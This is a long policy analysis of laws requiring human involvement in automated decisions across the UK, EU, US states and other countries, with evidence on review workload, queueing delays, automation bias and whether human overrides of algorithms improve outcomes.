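The reform changes less for lenders than it seems to, because many could already rely on contract or consent. It matters more to firms that have no contract with the person, such as a British credit agency in SCHUFA's position, which can rely on its legitimate interests and offer a review. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, because the CJEU gave it after the UK left the EU.

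The reform also gives ministers some control over how much human involvement is enough. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and Article 22D lets ministers define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Ministers could then decide, without a new Act, whether a 30-second glance at each file counts.

The European Commission apparently doesn't regard the change as a serious loss of protection. In December 2025, after the UK had passed the Act, the Commission renewed its decision that British law protects personal data well enough for that data to flow freely from the EU. A month earlier, it had proposed loosening the EU's own rule.

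### The EU's contract clause

The Commission made that proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to several EU digital laws. The proposal would have turned the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision into a list of conditions under which a firm may make such decisions. It would also have let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision.

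EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a ban on automated decisions with permission to make them. It warned that such decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also described the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

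Rewording the ban would probably change little by itself, because "allowed only if" and "banned unless" are logically equivalent. The new wording could still matter in close cases, since courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

The contract clause would change more. A rejected loan applicant could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary on the grounds that underwriters can do the work. The lender would still have to show that the decision itself is necessary for the contract, but this is easy because every loan requires a decision. The applicant could still ask for a person to review the decision afterwards, since the Commission kept that safeguard. Most lenders would therefore face roughly the same rules as under the UK reform, which requires them to offer human review on request but not to justify the automation first.

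National governments in the Council of the EU first removed the clause and then restored it in a weaker form.

| Date | Text | The ban | The contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposal | Reworded as a permission | In Article 22 |
| 20 February 2026 | First Council compromise | Kept | Removed |
| 17 April 2026 | Note on the second compromise | Kept | In recital 38 |
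| 22 June 2026 | Draft negotiating mandate | Kept | In recital 38 |
| 21 October 2026 | Agreed mandate | Probably kept | Probably in recital 38 |

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) interpreted the February text as removing the clause, and welcomed the change. It is clearer that the clause returned. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on the second compromise, describes Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. But it adds that recital 38, in the preamble, would clarify the contract exception by stating that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if automation were not the only way to make it.

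The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the June draft mandate, has the same clarification in recital 38. Under the recital, a firm with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This protects applicants from needless data collection, but the comparison covers only automated methods, not a decision by a human underwriter.

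Governments were due to approve the mandate at the end of June but delayed approval after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech technology association. Ambassadors agreed on document ST 14756/26 on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The late changes described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies, so recital 38 probably survived them.

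Moving the clause from the article to the preamble weakens it. A recital can't override an article, so a court could still hold that automation isn't necessary where underwriters could do the work. But "necessary" is vague, and a judge could look to recital 38 for what lawmakers meant by it. A lender could plausibly rely on the recital, though with more legal risk than under the Commission's version.

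### Who wants the clause, and who doesn't

The clause conflicts with the 2018 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "necessary" narrowly. Their joint opinion on the whole Omnibus, issued in February 2026, opposed a narrower definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council's presidency took the opinion into account in its second compromise.

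The main argument for the Omnibus is competitiveness. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the Council's version would reduce compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. Some businesses wanted more. In *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), FEDMA, a trade body for data-driven marketing, urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick agreement.

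For car loans, competitiveness is a weak reason to loosen Article 22. The GDPR also binds foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU, so an American lender gains no advantage over a French one when both lend to French customers. Human review raises costs for both, and borrowers pay for some of it. A better economic argument is that loosening the rule would make loans cheaper and faster. Competitiveness matters more for companies that build automated systems to sell abroad, because rivals elsewhere can test theirs at home under looser rules.

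It is hard to say how large any of these gains would be, because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, acknowledges that the lack of one made the negotiations harder. It also argues that simplification shouldn't alter the GDPR's core principles, and that larger changes could create legal uncertainty without making the rules much simpler. This caution helps explain why the contract clause ended up in a recital.

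The European Parliament could still remove the clause. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely kept an earlier committee draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and in October the political camps were still far from agreement, as Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

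*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. It can't negotiate with the Council until then, so the clause is unlikely to become law before the middle of 2027. EU leaders had asked for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026.

### The AI Act's delayed oversight duty

Lawmakers moved much faster on a separate part of the Omnibus that delays the human oversight duty in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

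Article 14 doesn't fit neatly among the five designs, because it generally requires that a person be able to intervene, not that anyone review a particular case. One loan officer could oversee a model that makes 1,000 decisions a day. If the model suddenly started rejecting most people who had recently moved house, an officer who tracks approval rates by group might notice within days and stop it. An underwriter who reads one file at a time might see nothing unusual. The duty therefore slows automation much less than reviewing every case would, though this kind of oversight may catch some faults more reliably.

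The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended Act postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready.

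Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament approved it in June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new deadlines took effect in July, Cornelißen reports, about eight months after the Commission proposed the package. The change to Article 22 is still under negotiation after more than a year. Postponing a duty is probably easier than rewriting a right, because supporters of the duty can believe they will still get it.

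Article 22 still applies during the delay, but a lender using a high-risk model in early 2027 won't yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements for the person overseeing it.

### Platform workers must get a human decision

The EU has tightened its rules for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

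Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform can't justify automatic suspensions by arguing that it needs them to manage thousands of drivers, or by having drivers agree to them when they sign up. The rule would clearly apply to suspensions like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

For other decisions that automated systems make or support, the directive lets a worker ask for an explanation from a human contact and then for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't. Software can therefore still make the fastest decisions without a person, such as which courier gets an order, but it can't end a courier's work for the platform.

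The directive also tries to stop human involvement from becoming nominal. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee and evaluate their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and platforms can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection matters because a reviewer whose employer rewards speed has little reason to disagree with the software.

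### California's rule on dismissals

California has adopted a similar rule for employers, SB 947, which will apply from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lists the bill as approved by the governor on 30 September 2026. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. When they rely primarily on one, they must also notify the worker, give access to data and have a person review the decision, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a summary by the employment law firm CDF Labor Law.

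In effect, this requires review of every case in a narrow class of decisions. It also covers more than a rule limited to solely automated decisions would. Suppose a warehouse manager receives a list of the ten least productive workers and dismisses all ten. The employer can say that a person decided, but the employer still relied primarily on the software, so the duties of review and notice should apply. It will be hard to show how much weight the manager gave the list.

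Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts that the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 after both houses passed it. Newsom objected that SB 7 would have required notices even for innocuous tools. A revised bill became law less than a year later, which suggests that the main obstacle was the breadth of the duties, not the idea that a person should decide on dismissals.

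In its analysis, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepts that automated systems can exceed human capabilities in efficiency and scale, but warns that relying on them for decisions that change people's lives can be hazardous without proper oversight. Supporters of the bill therefore didn't have to believe that people generally judge better than software. Better models would weaken the committee's argument only as far as they made such hazards rarer.

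### Doctors and insurers' denials

Several American states also require a human to make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. These laws apply mainly when the insurer says the treatment isn't medically necessary.

Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on these grounds. A doctor or another qualified health professional must decide. California already reserved such denials for health professionals, so the new law mostly protects that rule against the use of AI. In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director has had to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment. Texas goes further. Since September 2025, it has barred automated systems from making even part of an adverse decision, though insurers may still use them for administrative work and fraud detection.

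Such laws leave insurers free to automate approvals. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its software would approve 850. The software can approve those in seconds, and doctors have to review only the other 150, where an automated decision might harm the patient.

A one-sided rule also gives insurers a financial reason to approve cheap requests. If a doctor's review costs $40 and the requested scan costs $30, the insurer saves money by approving the scan without a review. Some patients will get care they don't need, and premiums may rise a little. A lending law with the same design would let a model grant loans but allow only a person to refuse them. Lenders would have more reason to approve doubtful loans, but only small ones, because a bad loan usually costs far more than a review.

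These state laws also have a large gap. Many big American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law largely shields such plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most workers with health coverage through an employer.

### Opt-outs and notices

California's privacy regulator has adopted weaker protections that cover a wider range of decisions. From January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give people notice before using automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. People can ask how the technology works and can generally opt out.

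Under the Californian rules, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose this, because only people unhappy with the result have a reason to appeal, whereas an opt-out requires a separate human process for anyone who prefers one. The rules may therefore often lead to human review on request instead of an opt-out.

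They also define human involvement quite strictly. A reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply to a business whose staff meet this standard in every case.

California's privacy act may have little effect on car lenders, since it exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, including much of what a loan applicant supplies. Federal credit law requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons they were rejected, but it doesn't entitle them to a human decision.

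China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them. They can also refuse to have such decisions made by automation alone. This right to refuse is closest to an opt-out, although people can use it after learning the result.

Brazil gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, but its law no longer requires the reviewer to be human. A Brazilian lender could in principle have a second model review the first model's refusals. The original 2018 version of the law required a human reviewer, but the government removed that requirement. Congress restored it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that included a right to human review.

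Australia has had no general right to a human decision, and its new rule only requires disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. A lender can comply by adding a few paragraphs to its privacy policy, so the rule itself won't slow lending.

### No single direction, but a common middle

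These changes don't all go in the same direction. The table leaves out the AI Act, whose duty lawmakers have postponed but not replaced with a weaker one.

| Decisions covered | Earlier rule | New or proposed rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most significant decisions in the UK | Ban with exceptions | Review on request | Looser |
| Contract decisions in the EU | Ban with a narrow exception | Ban with a wider exception, if adopted | Looser |
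| Account suspensions on EU work platforms | Ban with exceptions | A person decides every case | Stricter |
| Discipline and dismissal in California | No general rule on automation | A person takes part in every case | Stricter |
| Other significant decisions in California | No general rule | Opt-out or human appeal | Stricter |
| Significant decisions in Australia | No general rule | Notice only | Slightly stricter |

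The rules for ordinary decisions seem to be converging on a right to human review on request. The UK reached it by loosening a ban, and California comes close to it after starting with almost no rule. The EU would move towards it if recital 38 becomes law. General bans are therefore being loosened in some places, but automated decisions still face limits. Even in the UK, where an official taskforce recommended abolishing the rule, the government kept a right to ask for human review.

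Lawmakers are more willing to require a human decision when someone could lose their job or medical care. This matches public opinion fairly well, since experiments find that people most prefer human decision-makers when the decision is most serious. Organised groups also help to explain the pattern. Unions campaigned for California's rules on dismissals, and the state's medical association sponsored its law on insurers, while rejected loan applicants have no comparable organisation. Union and association members gain from these laws because they might otherwise suffer from bad decisions or lose work to software.

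The strictest rules also tend to cover decisions that are rare or that people can make without delaying much else. A delivery platform may assign tens of thousands of orders for every account it closes, so having a person approve closures hardly slows it, but it would be unworkable if a person had to assign every order. Medical denials are more frequent than dismissals, so the laws on insurers may slow automation more.

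Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their influence to weaken such laws. The record so far only partly supports this. Businesses lobbied for a more ambitious Omnibus and won a delay in the AI Act, but EU governments refused to turn Article 22 into a permission. In California, unions won a law after the governor had rejected an earlier version.

American state laws also face a threat from the federal government. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States have long regulated dismissals and insurance, so their rules in those areas may be harder to overturn than rules about AI models. But Congress could override many of them, and companies that operate nationwide have an obvious reason to ask it to.

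## How much time does human review add, and does it change the outcome?

Carefully reviewing every decision can take hundreds of times as much staff time as glancing at each one. Reviewers correct some errors, but they also accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones. In experiments where the AI was more accurate than the people, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone.

### How many hours review takes

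The staff time that a company spends on review is

reviewer time = number of decisions × share reviewed × time per review

Suppose a large lender makes 100,000 decisions a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 16,667 hours of staff time. Spending ten minutes on only the 2% of cases where applicants ask for a review would take about 333 hours, and looking at every case for 1.2 seconds would take about 33 hours.

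| How the lender reviews | Share reviewed | Time per review | Hours a day | Reviewers working eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, with care | 100% | 10 minutes | 16,667 | about 2,083 |
| On request | 2% | 10 minutes | 333 | about 42 |
| Every case, at a glance | 100% | 1.2 seconds | 33 | about 4 |

A law that requires a person to review every case lets the company decide how long each review takes, unless it also requires meaningful involvement, as Article 22 does. Cutting that time from ten minutes to 1.2 seconds saves even more work than reviewing only on request, so rushing reviews is an obvious way for a company under cost pressure to comply in form only.

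The burden of a ten-minute review depends on what the decision is worth. At €40 an hour, it costs about €6.70. A lender can absorb that on a €12,000 loan, but a delivery platform probably can't on an order that earns it a few euros.

### Why waiting grows faster than the work

An applicant may wait far longer than the ten minutes that a review takes, because other files are ahead in the queue. The wait depends mainly on how busy the reviewers are. For one reviewer, with files that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives

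average wait = average time per review × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With ten-minute reviews, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes |

When a reviewer goes from 90% to 99% busy, their work grows by only a tenth, but the wait becomes eleven times as long. Reviewers can't save idle minutes for the next rush, and one who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

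A team has shorter waits than one equally busy reviewer because somebody is more likely to be free, but waits still climb steeply near full capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic where 50 patients arrive each hour. Physicians can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes on average or make their own in ten. The chance that patients will wait stays modest until physicians are busy about 80% of the time, then rises sharply.

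The clinic needs five physicians if they confirm the AI's diagnoses and nine if they make their own. With Xiao's figures, the standard queueing formula for a team gives an average wait of about 4 minutes with the five physicians and 11 with the nine, who are busier. If the five physicians switched to making their own diagnoses, they could see only 30 patients an hour, and the queue would grow by 20 every hour. A regulator that suddenly demands more careful review could therefore cause long delays until companies hire more reviewers.

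Physicians in the model quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, rather than diagnose independently, unless they bear more than 60% of the cost of errors. The clinic minimises its own costs by making them bear 40%, so they choose quick confirmation. All these numbers are assumptions, as are Xiao's accuracy rates of 95% for physicians working alone and 90% for quick confirmation. If the AI were more accurate than the physicians, independent diagnosis could add both delay and errors.

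If a person must review every decision before it takes effect, everyone has to wait in the queue. Reviewing decisions only on request limits the wait to people who object, but some of them will have been wrongly refused, for example a loan applicant who goes without the money until the review is finished.

### A denial every 1.2 seconds

The 1.2 seconds in the example comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if each denial had taken ten minutes.

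Cigna's PXDX system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for that condition. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a doctor. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 in ten seconds.

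Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and that the system did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the company used the system to reject claims quickly. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans have sued the company, alleging that it failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

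The speed of these reviews changed which claims Cigna paid. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than reviewing it. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. A law that reserves denials for doctors therefore encourages insurers to approve small claims only if the doctor's review takes significant time.

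Reviewers may face pressure to work faster than they want to. Day, a former Cigna medical director, said the company had threatened to fire her unless she sped up, according to an investigation republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. She said the files nurses sent her increasingly contained errors that could have led to wrongful denials.

### How many people ask

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna used PXDX to deny his claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and many people would have given up on the $350 before an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna eventually paid.

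Appeals are also uncommon in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people. These plans often require doctors to get approval before treatment. In 2024 insurers decided 52.8 million such requests and denied 4.1 million in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, which is less than 1% of all decisions. This suggests that the 2% in the lending example is not too low.

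Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that a reversal may mean the denial was wrong or the original request lacked documents. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the other denials were probably right more often. But if only one in five of the 3.6 million unappealed denials was wrong, over 700,000 wrong denials would have gone uncorrected, nearly twice as many as appeals reversed.

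KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate may not really have fallen from 81%, because the new figures cover only six large insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers did not have to report how many people appealed.

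The median response to a standard request took about one day, although the rules allowed 14. KFF attributes this speed at least partly to the growing use of technology, including AI. The median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took, and 24% of insured adults told KFF in July 2025 that their insurer had, in the past two years, delayed care they needed.

Some people don't ask for a review because they don't know they can. In the Dutch data protection authority's April 2025 survey of 1,480 residents, 37% didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land (2026). Real awareness may be even lower. The researchers had made up a right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% said they had it, so some of those who recognised the real right may have been guessing too.

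Nineteen percent of respondents said that an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the authority and 39% did not complain. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could.

Better public information about the right would add little work compared with reviewing every case. Suppose only 63% of the lender's applicants know about the right, and they make all the requests. If everyone knew and asked at the same rate, requests would rise from 2% to about 3.2%, and review time from 333 hours a day to about 529. That is still about 3% of the time needed to review every case carefully.

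### Accepting the machine's mistakes

More review helps only if reviewers notice errors, and automation bias can keep them from doing so. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a loan officer might miss a forged payslip in a file that the model marked low-risk. In a commission error, a reviewer follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The officer might refuse an applicant whom the model rated high-risk, although the file shows that the model counted the same debt twice.

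Experts make such mistakes too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

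Bad advice from a person can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, who gave participants human-written medical advice but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in checking someone else's answer, in which case a person reviewing another person's work would have the same problem.

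Studies measure automation bias differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses how often participants agreed with the AI. But people also agree with an AI because it is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first reached the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. This excludes cases that the reviewer would have got wrong without advice.

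Reviewers also miss more errors when correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in companies' emissions reports. Half only had to mark figures as wrong, and the others also had to supply the right ones. Those with the extra work let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

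Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, a loan officer may notice a misplaced digit in an applicant's income but miss that the model has treated a one-off bonus as regular pay.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct figures. Studies of algorithm aversion rarely measure this benefit of distrust. If distrust fades as people get used to AI, human review may become less effective even if the law still requires it.

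### Overruling the machine when it is right

Reviewers can also do harm by changing decisions that were right. Let e be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of right decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose reviewers correct half of the machine's errors and wrongly change 4% of its right decisions. If the machine gets 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewers remove 50 errors and add 36. If it gets 50 wrong, they remove 25 and add 38. If it gets 10 wrong, they remove 5 and add about 40. As the machine improves, the same reviewers go from reducing total errors to increasing them, unless they learn to intervene less often.

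Bail judges provide some of the best evidence from real decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large American city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained about 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released over half of those it would have detained.

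A judge who detains more people will have fewer defendants who miss court or commit new offences, even if the judge chooses badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% the algorithm rated lowest risk.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released defendants similar to those whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used the outcomes of those releases to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

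On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

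In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant from one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence.

The result depends on the quality of the tool, so it may not hold for every court. In a randomised trial of another pretrial risk score, replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate. But the result is consistent with the evidence on hiring, where Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who more often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner.

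Experiments on many other tasks show that the effect of combining people with AI depends on which performs better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Positive numbers in the table mean that the combination did better.

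| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments in the pool used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

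The relevant comparison depends on what would happen without the review. Adding a model should improve the lender's decisions if it would otherwise use underwriters alone, but if it would otherwise let the model decide, adding a reviewer helps only where the reviewer is the better judge. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so people probably outperform it on fewer tasks now. The results also vary widely between experiments, and most come from artificial settings in which people had little information that the AI lacked.

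### The case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments have made human oversight a central safeguard without evidence that it works. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

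Green points to reviewers who trusted algorithms too much and others who trusted them too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, while judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants. Explanations of an algorithm's output are a common remedy, but they can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong.

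Green also finds a contradiction in official guidance. Under some guidelines, regulators should treat a machine's decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. This encourages reviewers to override the machine, but most evidence suggests that overrides make decisions worse. He argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

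Like other critics of nominal review, Green also objects that ineffective oversight makes bad algorithms look legitimate and shifts the blame to junior officials. Better reviewers would weaken this objection only if the agency gave them the power to report faults in the system and get them fixed.

### Would better reviewers do better?

Supporters of human review can reply that hurried or inexperienced reviewers are a poor test of it, and that trained reviewers with enough time and authority would do better. The evidence supports parts of this.

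**Training and experience.** *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a rate of automation bias, or following incorrect advice, of 3.9% among cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and 9.0% among the general public. But the cadets did not seem more willing to follow correct advice, and they differ from the public in more than their training. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. According to research that Green cites, automation bias can persist after training and even after instructions to verify the machine's output. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant.

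Reviewers can't correct a decision without the authority to change it, but authority alone isn't enough. The bail judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and most of them used this power badly.

The evidence on whether more time improves review is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences, people who took longer missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct figures. The bail study doesn't test unhurried review, because judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might have done better.

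Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no consistent difference either. A larger or more attainable bonus might have worked better.

Having relevant information that the machine lacks seems to matter more. The best bail judges apparently used such information well. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of child neglect. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that reoffending fell when parole officers moved people to stricter supervision than an algorithm had recommended. The officers may have had information that the algorithm lacked, but stricter supervision might also have reduced reoffending among people chosen at random.

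*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the regulator's summary of a Dutch consultation, reports that some respondents argued that meaningful review is impossible when nobody can explain an algorithm in understandable terms. This is true if the reviewer has only the score to go on. But a loan officer who can phone the applicant's employer and learn that a job is permanent can tell that the model wrongly treated it as temporary, even without understanding how the model works.

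Accountability may also make reviewers more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically checks any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. Insurers in that programme reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has an automatic outside check. A government inspectorate has suggested that the check encourages insurers to look more closely, though the programmes differ in many other ways.

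### Speed or scrutiny

A 1.2-second review keeps nearly all the speed of automation, but it gives the reviewer no time to read a file. Such a reviewer approves almost everything, so the remaining errors are the machine's. If the machine is more accurate than the reviewers, these quick approvals can produce better decisions than ten-minute reviews. The main drawback of so short a review is that applicants may wrongly believe someone has considered their case.

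Careful review takes 500 times as long and gives the applicant real scrutiny, but the lender may spend 16,667 hours on it and end up with more errors. It could use far fewer hours by giving only the difficult cases to its best reviewers. If the best tenth of its 2,083 reviewers spent an hour on each case, they could examine about 1,667 cases a day.

The lender would have to find out who those reviewers were, which could take years of repayment data. Experience may be a poor guide, since the best bail judges had served about as long as the others. The lender would also have to choose the right cases. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work between people and AI in advance, and the average gain in those three, 0.22, could be due to chance.

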